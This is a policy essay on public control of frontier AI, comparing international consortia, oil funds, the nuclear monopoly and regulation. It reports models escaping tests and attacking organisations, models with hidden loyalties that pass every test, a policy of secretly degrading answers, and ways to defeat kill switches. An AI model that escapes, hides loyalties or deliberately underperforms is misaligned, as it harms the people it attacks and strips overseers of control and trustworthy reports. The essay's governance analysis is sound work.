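*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that a multinational consortium run the only facility in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. American officials proposed similar international control of atomic energy after the Second World War. *Taking control* (2023) combines such a facility with a global cap on compute. Without competitors, the facility's researchers could take as long as they needed to make their systems safe, and the consortium would distribute the benefits worldwide.

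*Taking control* predicts that the consortium would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI. But the facility would have closed buildings, an isolated network and security clearances, so citizens would depend entirely on the representatives allowed inside to oversee it. Whether this oversight was democratic would depend on who could choose and dismiss those representatives.

The monopoly would make a seizure by the host country much more dangerous. The host would capture the world's only advanced AI, and every other country would have to start again from much weaker systems. If a large power refused to join, the consortium would have to tolerate a competitor or try to shut it down. *Taking control* gives the consortium the job of preventing illegal development elsewhere. Doing that to a country with nuclear weapons could mean war.

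### Intelsat and its voting rules

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) finds a more promising example in satellite communications. In the early 1960s the United States could have built a network alone. AT&T wanted to build one but had little commercial reason to serve developing countries, which the government wanted to reach before they turned to the Soviet Union. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and manage a global system. By 1969 it covered every continent.

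Intelsat's members invested money and received a return on it. Their votes depended on how much they were likely to use the system, which Intelsat at first estimated from international telephone traffic. This gave the United States about 60% of the votes. Countries that joined later reduced everyone's share, but together they could never hold more than 17%, so the American share could not fall below 50.5%.

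Fourteen kinds of important decision needed American support plus another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so the Americans also needed some European support. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

The allies accepted American dominance partly because they could not build a rival system and partly because the agreement was temporary. New terms in 1973 capped the American share at 40% and began moving day-to-day management away from COMSAT, the private American company that had run the system. The United States had expected to lose influence as other countries caught up, but in an intelligence explosion its lead might grow. Forethought acknowledges that the country might then be less willing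 to promise to give up influence later. It could also break such a promise more easily.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies the model to AI. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries important to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Members would need the project's permission to use more than 10²⁷ calculations to train any model.

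| Holder | Share of equity | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion |
| All countries that follow the rules | 10% | Half divided equally, half by population |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries can vote, companies and individuals cannot |

Votes would be proportional to equity. Most decisions would need only a simple majority, which the United States would hold alone. Major decisions, such as releasing the weights or choosing the principles the AI must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. The founders would together hold 67% of the votes, just enough to pass any decision without the support of other countries.

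The rule about companies could weaken even this limit. If companies bought the whole 23% and their shares didn't count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or slightly more than two-thirds of the votes. Only the need for six founders would then restrain it. A treaty could avoid this by fixing the American share of votes at 52%.

India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would receive roughly 1% of the equity unless it bought more. Forethought calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may be the only feasible alternative to control by one country. Voters in most founding countries would not have much influence either. The eight smaller founders, including Britain, would average less than 2% of the votes each. British voters who disliked a decision could vote out their government, but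 that government would have had little power over the decision.

Non-member countries that did not train frontier models without permission would get a share of the profits, cheap but restricted access to the AI, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. They would have no control rights to enforce that promise.

### If the United States took over, or China stayed out

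Half the project's compute would be in the United States. To prevent an American takeover, Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed.

Both protections have weak points. A data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run a model, so it might already hold a usable copy when soldiers arrived. The soldiers could also cut the connection that carried the shutdown signal. Safer chips would stop working unless they kept receiving permission from abroad, and would decrypt the weights only inside hardware the host could not open. Even then, the United States would probably have the contractor's staff, who might be able to rebuild the system. The Netherlands could refuse to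 sell more chipmaking machines, but the chips already in American data centres would keep working.

Forethought proposes inviting China to join as an ordinary member, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make this easier. But China would have to give up independent frontier training and accept an American majority on most decisions, so it might well refuse. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. This did Intelsat little harm because the Soviet Union was behind in the technology and its system remained small.

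Chinese AI developers are only months behind American ones, and a rival AI project could be far more dangerous than a rival satellite network. If China expected the coalition to become a world government, it might steal the weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack the data centres. Forethought proposes offering outsiders large benefits and credible assurances. The assurances are harder to provide, because the coalition's members might soon be strong enough to break them without consequences.

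The United States might also refuse to join. Its allies have more leverage than they had in 1964, because the United States needs their chipmaking equipment and some of their researchers. They could threaten to withhold both or to close their markets to American AI, but they would have to do so while the United States still depended on them.

### The greatest concentration of power

Davidson and Hadshar, in their research note for Forethought, called a single Western project an extreme concentration of power. A world project would be more extreme because it would also remove foreign competitors. At present, people can sometimes escape a government that persecutes them by moving to another country, and a state that misuses AI must consider how other states with AI will respond. If one organisation ran all advanced AI, no outsider could match it.

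Forethought replies that members of a coalition would restrain one another, because each would fear domination by the rest. It adds that few democratic leaders want to be dictators, so a group of them is much safer than one. If each of nine leaders had an independent 10% chance of wanting to be a dictator, a project run by one of them would carry a 10% risk, but the chance that at least six wanted it would be about 1 in 16,000.

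The real benefit would be much smaller than calculated, because authoritarian ideas spread between countries and a weak government may go along with a powerful ally. The calculation also covers only decisions that require the support of six founders, and Forethought's voting rules would let the United States make most other decisions alone.

Members could limit the project further by splitting its powers. One body could train the models, another could own the data centres, and a third, with staff from countries outside the founding group, could inspect both. These divisions would make a coalition safer than a single national project, as long as no member could override them by force. The coalition still might not be safer than several well-regulated private developers, and Forethought lists concentration of power among its main hesitations about its own plan.

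### What governments had agreed by December 2026

Governments have mostly discussed testing and oversight. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). That month, President Trump brought together AI executives, who signed an agreement that *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as mainly self-regulation.

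On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and ten companies as the first signatories, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic. Others joined later, and on 23 November Macron said 18 national leaders had joined. But the United States and China, which have the leading developers, were not among the first signatories, and neither were Google and Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks.

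Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate". The text in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also commits them to mechanisms for shutting models down, even during training and internal use. These mechanisms could matter a great deal in an intelligence explosion, much of which might happen before any release, but the developers would operate them themselves.

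At the Barbados summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to create, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include common approaches to testing and basic transparency requirements. The next day he told the Security Council that "power on this scale cannot go unaccountable", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the plan.

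The UN reaches countries that other talks leave out. Guterres said 111 of the countries at its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in a discussion on AI. But neither his proposal nor the Paris Call would transfer shares, votes, model weights or data centres to anyone. The United States has been willing to join a smaller group for a different purpose. In November it agreed with eight partners to protect AI supply networks from risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026).

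Participants in Barbados came closer to shared control when they proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies set up regional pools of AI chips. The pools would give countries a basic level of computing power, far less than they would need to train a frontier system.

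## What public ownership of oil and nuclear technology shows

Many states own the oil under their land, and in 1946 the US government took sole ownership of the materials used in nuclear bombs. These cases are a guide to what can happen if a state owns frontier AI, which might let the state live on income that few of its citizens help to produce, as oil can, and might let a few people overpower everyone else, as nuclear weapons do.

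### Why oil can make a government less accountable

The resource curse is the harm that natural wealth can do to a country's economy, society or politics. The geographer Richard Auty first used the term in print in 1993. Much of the political harm follows the pattern Drago and Laine describe in rentier states, whose governments need little from their citizens. People who pay taxes can ask for a say in return, but a government with oil money can instead win support with cheap fuel and public jobs, and pay for a large police force.

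Researchers disagree about how strong the curse is. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and found no robust link between oil income and dictatorship. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to hold back democracy only after the 1970s. By then governments had nationalised much of the industry and were collecting profits that foreign companies used to keep. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil harmed democracy mostly after states took ownership of it.

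### Five former Soviet republics

In *Oil is Not a Curse* (2010), the political scientists Jones Luong and Weinthal blame the form of ownership instead of the oil. They compared five former Soviet republics with large oil or gas reserves. All five inherited Soviet institutions in 1991 but chose different owners for the industry, which makes the comparison a rough natural experiment.

The book distinguishes owning the industry from controlling it. A state has ownership with control if its own companies run the fields and foreign firms work only as contractors. It has ownership without control if it keeps the legal title while foreign firms manage production under long contracts.

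| Country | Main owner after independence | Who ran production |
|---|---|---|
| Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan | State | State companies |
| Azerbaijan | State | Largely foreign companies |
| Kazakhstan | Foreign companies | Foreign companies |
| Russia, until about 2004 | Private Russian companies | Private Russian companies |

Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan had other options. According to *Two Versions of Rentierism*, the book's chapter on them, several foreign companies were eager to buy in, and Enron sent a representative to Uzbekistan before signing a deal. Turkmenistan's president, Saparmurat Niyazov, gave the population free gas, electricity and water, and boasted that people could "feel the support of the state" every hour. They could not vote him out, and in 1999 a compliant assembly made him president for life.

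Jones Luong and Weinthal judged each form of ownership by the taxes and public spending that followed. Under state ownership with control, the officials who set the oil industry's taxes and the managers who pay those taxes belong to the same small elite. Both benefit from vague accounts, and while oil money keeps coming in, neither has much reason to build a tax system for the rest of the economy. In Russia around 2000, private owners and the government could each hurt the other, and neither fully knew the other's finances, so both wanted written rules. Russia rewrote its tax code and in 2004 set up a fund to save oil revenue.

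*The Myth of the Resource Curse*, the book's last chapter, concludes that ownership helps explain why the five countries developed so differently up to the mid-2000s. Weinthal and Jones Luong had argued in 2006 that private domestic ownership, though "rarely proposed and often maligned", would do more to constrain leaders in some countries.

*Response to Miriam R. Lowi's review of Oil Is Not a Curse* (2013) sets out the three main doubts that Lowi, a political scientist, had about the book. She asked whether Russia's oil industry was really private, whether the two kinds of state ownership differ fundamentally, and whether the book had properly considered other reasons why countries chose different owners.

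The doubt about Russia is serious. Private ownership did not restrain the Kremlin for long. In 2003 the authorities arrested the main owner of Yukos, one of the country's largest oil companies, and the following year a state company took over Yukos's biggest fields. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* concludes that oil explains very little of the change in Russia's political system since 1985. Jones Luong and Weinthal themselves found that the two forms of state ownership had almost identical results from the late 1960s to the early 1990s.

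Weak opposition may also lead to full state ownership, because a ruler who faces little of it is freer to keep the whole industry. Private ownership has no clear advantage for growth either. Among the former Soviet oil states, fully state-owned industries seem to have contributed most to growth, although there are too few countries to generalise.

A comparison of five countries cannot settle the matter, but it does give a plausible reason for caution about public ownership where citizens cannot replace their rulers. A private owner may insist on clear rules to protect itself, as Anthropic did when it took the Pentagon to court. If the state owns and runs the whole industry, nobody inside it has that motive.

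### How the Norwegian and Alaskan funds work

Norway and Alaska are the most familiar examples of oil wealth that has benefited the public. By law, all the Norwegian state's net income from oil and gas goes into a sovereign wealth fund. The Norwegian Government's *Government Pension Fund Act* (2020) requires the fund to invest abroad and allows withdrawals only by a vote of parliament. Since 2001, another rule has limited withdrawals, over time, to the fund's expected return after inflation. That estimate was 4% until 2017 and is now 3%, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Norwegian Fiscal Policy Framework*. The ministry is formally responsible for the fund, and a branch of the central bank invests the money.

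Norway's oil fund held 22,014 billion kroner at the end of September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026), or $2.3 trillion, according to Jornal Económico's *Noruega* (2026). Money withdrawn from the fund goes into the government's budget rather than to individual Norwegians. The 2027 budget proposal would withdraw 608.4 billion kroner, or 2.7% of the fund, according to Kommunal Rapport's *Dette er nøkkeltallene i statsbudsjettet* (2026). A deal on 25 November added 7.4 billion kroner, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Budsjettavtalen* (2026), bringing the total to about $11,500 in public spending per resident.

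Alaskans voted in 1976 to put part of their state's oil revenue into a permanent fund. The state constitution protects the principal. Each year the state withdraws 5% of the fund's average value over five years, and the legislature divides this money between public services and a dividend for residents. The legislature can also spend the fund's accumulated earnings by a simple majority. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, which manages the fund, wants the constitution to protect those earnings too.

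| | Norway | Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2026 | $2.3 trillion | $87.9 billion |
| Value per resident | About $410,000 | About $120,000 |
| Yearly withdrawal | About 3%, over time | 5% of a five-year average |
| Who decides how to spend it | Parliament | State legislature |
| Cash payment per person in 2026 | None | $1,200 |

The value for Alaska is the end-of-July figure from the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Committed to Alaskans*. The payment included $200 to help with energy costs, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

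Alaskans argue about the dividend every year. In 2026 a state House committee proposed about $3,800 while Senate leaders wanted $1,000, according to KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026). The Senate largely got its way. Keithley, who campaigns against dividend cuts, calculates in *The Friday column* (2026) that the formula in state law would have paid roughly $3,900. But Alaska's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the legislature does not have to pay the formula amount. As a result, the dividend has varied widely, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025, according to the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders. An AI dividend that depended on a yearly vote could shrink in the same way, and people who had lost their jobs to AI would feel the cut much more.

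### Whether the funds or the democracies deserve the credit

Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for decades when it struck oil in 1969, and it did not create its oil fund until 1990. Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan set up oil funds in 1999 and 2000, and Kazakhstan used Norway's as a model. Neither country became a democracy, and in 2003 Azerbaijan's president handed power to his son. The Fulcrum calls Saudi Arabia's enormous fund a slush fund for unaccountable leaders and cites a golf league that quickly lost $6 billion.

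Britain found oil in the North Sea at about the same time as Norway, but it created no national fund and spent the revenue as it arrived. It still remained a democracy. So the fund explains why Norway still has the money, but Norway's older institutions better explain why its citizens can decide what to do with it. *Curse or Blessing*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, compares resource economies around the world and also finds that the quality of institutions matters most.

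Norway and Alaska give some reason to think that a government could rely on income from an AI fund and remain democratic. Norway planned to cover 26.8% of its 2026 budget with money from its oil fund, according to the Norwegian Government's *Fiscal policy in 2026*. Alaska's oil fund supplies more than 60% of the revenue its legislature can spend freely. Voters in both places can still dismiss their governments. However, those governments still need people to staff hospitals, police forces and most private businesses, and nobody knows how well either democracy would function if they did not.

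The Norwegian state controls oil production by deciding who may drill, taxing profits at 78%, and owning two-thirds of the main producer, Equinor. It has never used its fund for this purpose. The fund invests abroad and cannot hold more than 10% of the voting shares in a listed company. A country that copied only the fund would get Norway's income rights without its control rights. The Hoover Institution makes a different objection, that Norway built its fund from petroleum revenue while the Sanders bill would take shares in existing AI companies.

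### The public monopoly on nuclear technology

President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, a year after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The law created the Atomic Energy Commission and made it the sole owner of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The commission also owned the plants that made this material in quantity, and nobody could build a nuclear weapon without government authority. Five civilians, appointed by the president with the Senate's consent, ran the commission. The War Department had backed a bill that would have let serving officers hold these posts, but many of the scientists who built the bomb campaigned against that bill.

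Contractors still did much of the work. General Electric operated the Hanford plutonium plant, for example, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. From 1954, Congress let companies own nuclear reactors under licence, but never nuclear weapons.

The US government's nuclear monopoly achieved its most important aim, since no American company or private citizen has ever had a nuclear bomb. The Atomic Energy Commission did less well as a regulator. It had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe, and critics accused it of neglecting safety. In 1974 Congress abolished it and gave the two jobs to separate agencies. A government that owned AI companies would have a similar conflict of interest.

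### How one person came to control the bomb

The 1946 law allowed the president to have the weapons delivered to the armed forces "for such use as he deems necessary", and it gave Congress no vote on using them. Truman had already claimed the decision for himself on 10 August 1945, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, when he ordered the military to drop no more atomic bombs without his permission. When the military asked for custody of the bombs in 1948, Truman refused because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to use one. By the early 1960s the armed forces held most of the weapons, but the decision to use them still belonged to the president.

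No law requires a president to get anyone's agreement before ordering a nuclear attack. Officers check that the order comes from the president, and the first missiles can leave within minutes. Launching a missile takes at least two officers, which guards against a rogue officer acting alone but doesn't limit the president's power to order an attack.

Secrecy has made it harder for Congress to intervene. In 1943 Senator Truman was investigating waste in war spending, and his staff began asking about Hanford. Secretary of War Henry Stimson asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman got a full briefing on the bomb only after he became president in April 1945. Soviet spies had told Stalin about the project well before that.

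The 1946 law also set up a joint committee of Congress, which the commission had to keep fully informed. The committee became influential, but its members could not share most of what they learned with other legislators or with voters. In late 1949 the commission's scientific advisers and three of its five commissioners opposed a rapid programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which would be far more powerful than existing atomic bombs. Truman overruled them in January 1950 after very little public debate.

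Officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. In a 1947 memo, the commission told staff to classify documents about radiation experiments on people if they might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. A government AI project would also have legitimate secrets, and its managers would have the same temptation to hide mistakes among them.

### Critics and defenders of presidential control

The historian Garry Wills argues in *Bomb Power* (2010) that the atomic bomb made the American presidency more powerful. The secret wartime project to build it became a model for later secret agencies and budgets. A president who could destroy another country without asking Congress found it easier to claim other powers, including the power to start smaller wars. Wills may overstate the bomb's effect, because presidents had greatly expanded their powers in earlier wars too. But those powers usually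 shrank when the war ended, whereas the permanent nuclear threat gave later presidents a reason to keep theirs.

Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature, goes further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), arguing that nuclear weapons are incompatible with democracy, whoever owns them. A conventional war needs the consent of many people, because Congress has to declare it and soldiers have to fight it. Nuclear weapons let a handful of people kill millions without that consent, so Scarry would abolish them. Her reasoning would apply equally to an army of autonomous drones.

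Defenders of the existing system reply that Congress cannot meet in the minutes before a missile lands, and that an elected civilian should make the decision rather than a general. In *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), the political scientist Peter Feaver describes the difficulty of ensuring that the weapons always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise. To help with this, the United States began fitting some of them with coded locks in the 1960s. Civilian control over the military has been a considerable success in this respect, since no president has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and no officer has fired one without permission.

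The need for speed is a good reason to let a president order nuclear retaliation alone, but not a first strike. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have proposed since 2016 to require a declaration of war from Congress before a nuclear first strike, but Congress has not agreed.

In the meantime, the main protection against a reckless order is that an officer might refuse it. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the US nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers need not follow an illegal order. When a senator asked what would happen after a refusal, Kehler said he did not know exactly. In 1973, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could be sure an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

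### The failure of the Baruch Plan

The United States also proposed putting nuclear technology under international ownership. In a March 1946 report, a State Department committee concluded that inspections alone would not be enough, because a country could use the same materials and many of the same plants for either electricity or bombs. It recommended that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. In June, the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations, adding that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

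Under the plan, the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and without Soviet agreement it went no further. Stalin was already building a bomb, which his scientists tested in 1949, so he might have refused any plan that let inspectors into his country.

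America's nuclear monopoly caused trouble with its allies. British and Canadian scientists had helped build the bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with their countries. Britain built its own bomb and tested it in 1952. An American AI project that shut out its allies could likewise push them to build competing systems.

### What the oil and nuclear records support together

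In both cases, public ownership determined who received the income or held the dangerous material, but not whether citizens could control what the owner did. Norway and Turkmenistan, for example, both gave the state a large part of the oil industry, but the results for their citizens were very different.

Strong democratic institutions gave the public much more control over oil money than over nuclear weapons. Norway's parliament can see how large the country's oil fund is and has months each year to debate how much to withdraw. The United States was also an established democracy in 1946, but its legislators lost nearly all influence over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which was secret and might have to be made in minutes.

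A fund that owned AI shares would be more like the Norwegian case, and in a healthy democracy citizens could probably hold its managers to account. A secret national AI project would be more like the nuclear case, even if voters had elected the president who ran it.

### Where AI differs from oil and bombs

A government would find a monopoly on frontier AI harder to keep than its monopoly on fissile material, because a thief can copy stolen model weights but not stolen plutonium. Chips are more like uranium, since they are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Oil companies cannot escape Norway's 78% tax by moving an oil field to another country, but an AI company may be able to move much of its work abroad.

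AI can also improve itself. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years, but its existing bombs did not speed up the design of the next ones. In an intelligence explosion, a monopoly of the same length could give its owner a much larger advantage.

Nuclear weapons are also almost useless for spying on opponents or winning elections, so presidents' restraint with them since 1945 is weak evidence about how they would use frontier AI. An official could misuse AI many times without anyone noticing.

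Finally, AI can replace the people who operate it. In 1974, when President Nixon was close to resigning, his defence secretary, James Schlesinger, worried about his state of mind. Schlesinger later said he had told military commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House. He had no clear legal authority for this, and it could have worked only because the president needed people to carry out his orders. An automated force would have nobody in that role unless its designers included someone.

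## Limiting owners by regulation instead of ownership

Supporters of regulation want the public to be able to restrain the people who control frontier AI without buying or seizing their companies, much as aviation regulators can ground an airliner without owning its manufacturer. Governments could inspect models and keep them off the market, restrict what AI may do for its operators, spread access to it, or tax the profits.

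### Inspections and sales bans

The European Union has some of the broadest powers of this kind. The European Commission's AI Office has enforced the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Companies that make the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

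If a company's written answers are not enough, the AI Office can test its model. *Article 92* of the EU AI Act also lets the European Commission appoint independent experts and request access to source code. Under *Article 93*, the Commission can then ask the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales, and a lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that refusing to cooperate is punishable in itself.

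These powers limit an owner's right to decide how a model is used, mainly by restricting who can get it. They could slow a runaway lead as long as the leading developer needed European customers. They would deter a developer less if it wanted its best model mainly for its own research. If that developer had $50 billion in sales, it would risk a fine of at most $1.5 billion, a small fraction of the investment OpenAI announced in February.

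The first cases concern models that escaped from tests. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January, but the Commission says it is still assessing the replies.

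Some lawyers think the AI Act does not cover the incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service, as well as AI that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research. In an intelligence explosion, a developer might use its most powerful model for months to build the next one without selling it to anyone, so the Act's ability to limit that developer depends heavily on whether these exemptions cover internal use.

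*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) argues that the Act's exemptions for testing and research mostly do not cover AI systems that a company uses internally. A company can put a system into service by supplying it for its "own use in the Union", so the testing exemption ends once staff start relying on the system. The other exemption covers only scientific research, which the Act distinguishes from research aimed at a product. Under a similar distinction in EU chemicals law, experiments with less than a tonne of a substance a year, under controlled conditions, count as scientific research, while scaling up a factory process counts as product research. Training a company's next commercial model looks much more like scaling up a factory process.

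There are good arguments that the EU AI Act does not cover models used only inside a company. A model that only Californian staff use may not be in use "in the Union", although the Act might still apply if its output is used there. The Act's preamble also excludes some purely internal processes that do not affect people's rights. Pistillo calls the question open. California's Senate Bill 53, by contrast, expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The EU should adopt a similarly explicit rule, since a court might take years to settle the meaning of "scientific research".

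American federal policy is much weaker. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, notes that the order expressly states that it is not intended to create compulsory licensing. The order therefore limits an owner's rights only if the owner agrees.

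Even a developer that cooperated fully could use a model internally for as long as it liked before the review. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The public also knew little about the reviews. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not published the testing framework it finished in August.

### Rules against coups, and AI that obeys the law

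A sales ban would not stop a coup, because the plotters would keep their best AI to themselves. Forethought proposes restricting the people who hold the model weights and direct the systems. Developers would train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, evade security or give a later model a hidden loyalty. Governments would write these limits into laws and contracts.

Such misuse can be hard to recognise. Someone looking for weaknesses in a military network may want to repair them or exploit them, and much of the political work behind a seizure of power, such as lobbying, is legal. Forethought therefore wants developers to keep records and look for patterns across many sessions. It also wants AI systems to alert independent outsiders if somebody asks for help with a coup.

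A model with a hidden loyalty might behave perfectly in every test. To find the loyalty, auditors would need the model's weights, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code. Developers could also make a digital fingerprint of the weights after training. If anyone later altered the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty added during training, so different teams would control different stages of the work and check one another's code.

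Auditing would be hardest if one project were far ahead, which is also when it would matter most. Outsiders might not know the project's techniques for hiding loyalties in its models, and AI that helped with the audit might itself be disloyal. Auditors would have a better chance if they started with today's models and had full access to each new generation.

Forethought also recommends that armies buy AI from several companies and that nobody command enough military AI to stage a coup alone. If one company's drones had a hidden loyalty, drones from the others might be able to stop them. But having several suppliers gives less protection against a president who openly demands obedience, because the government can switch from a company that refuses to one that agrees, as the Pentagon did.

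*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, as soldiers and officials are supposed to. The law would give the agents duties without treating them as people. Governments would have to show that their agents obeyed the law before using them for important work, because punishing whoever gave an illegal order would come too late if that person had already taken over the government.

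Law-following AI could prevent some coups and preserve subordinates' ability to refuse orders, a kind of bargaining power that people would otherwise lose to automation. But somebody has to decide what the law means. If a president claims an emergency power and parliament says it does not exist, an AI that follows the president's lawyers offers almost no protection. An AI that waits for a court to rule would be safer. In a dictatorship, law-following AI might make things worse by enforcing oppressive laws that a human police officer would sometimes ignore.

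A leader planning a coup could try to remove all these safeguards first. Forethought accepts that many would be vulnerable, but expects some to survive because no single person could switch them off. For example, a contract's limits could be built into the software, and any change could require approval from both the company and the government. A leader would also have fewer excuses to remove safeguards that reduce productivity only slightly.

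### Giving more people access to AI

A government could instead make powerful AI harder to monopolise, for example by requiring developers to publish their models' weights. Developers would then lose their exclusive right to hold a model and could no longer cut anyone off from it. This would help competitors keep up with the leader and make it harder for people plotting to seize power to have abilities that nobody else had. The main objection is that terrorists and criminals could download and misuse the same weights, and nobody could take them back.

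Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, accepts that such risks are real but warns against using them to justify central control. In Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), he points out that the United States did have many Soviet spies during the McCarthy era, and that the National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its surveillance. Barak thinks that, in hindsight, the loss of freedom was not worth it. He wants society to invest in safeguards and judge both the dangers and the remedies by evidence.

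Barak's examples are a good reason to distrust officials who cite a threat and ask for more power, but they are less helpful in deciding whether to publish a particular model. A government can end a surveillance programme after discovering it was a mistake, but it cannot recall published weights that could help someone make a biological weapon. Barak mainly argues that nobody should have a monopoly on advanced AI, and several developers could prevent a monopoly without publishing every model.

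In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski proposes as a compromise a research commons where scientists from many institutions would work with advanced models and large amounts of compute. He does not want openness at all costs, but he argues that safety depends on finding mistakes, which is easier when more capable people can look for them. He criticises Anthropic for a policy, since reversed, under which it could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI. He thinks a private company should not have assumed it had the right to make that decision.

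A commons could check developers' claims and train people who did not depend on those developers for a job. Konwinski concedes that its budget would not match those of the largest companies. During an intelligence explosion, it would need access to the companies' unreleased systems, because its researchers might otherwise be studying AI that was far behind.

Access could also depend on how dangerous each ability is. Forethought would share AI that gives strategic advice widely, including with all political parties, so that no president or executive had a much better adviser than everyone else. People defending important computer systems would get hacking abilities before the public did. Weapons design would remain secret, but several government bodies would oversee it. This answers the misuse objection better than publishing everything would, but somebody would have to enforce the rules about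 who gets access.

Competition law can also preserve rivals by limiting what owners may do with a dominant company. For instance, it can block a merger or ban contracts that shut competitors out. But in the United States, a company may lawfully become a monopoly by making a better product, so a lead that came entirely from better AI research might not break competition law. Cases are also slow. The US government sued Google over its dominance in online search in October 2020, and a judge ruled against the company in August 2024.

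### Taxes and the Windfall Clause

Taxes limit owners' rights to income, so they address the shift of income from workers to owners. They do not transfer votes, model weights or the power to direct a system. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposes a voluntary version in which AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of their profits if these ever become enormous compared with the world economy. Companies might agree because the promise would cost them nothing unless they became extraordinarily rich.

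Suppose a company promised 1% of any profit between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of any profit between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. If world output were $120 trillion and the money went equally to 8.2 billion people, the payments would be as follows:

| Company's yearly profit | Total payment | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|
| $2.4 trillion (2% of world output) | $0.25 trillion | $31 |
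| $12 trillion (10%) | $2.2 trillion | $265 |
| $24 trillion (20%) | $8.2 trillion | About $1,000 |

Unlike the Sanders fund, such a clause could pay people outside the United States. But a developer that spent nearly all its revenue on research might report little profit while its power was growing fastest. In the last row of the table, the company would still keep almost $16 trillion a year and all its control over the AI. A court might struggle to make a company that powerful keep its promise, and a tax collector would have the same problem.

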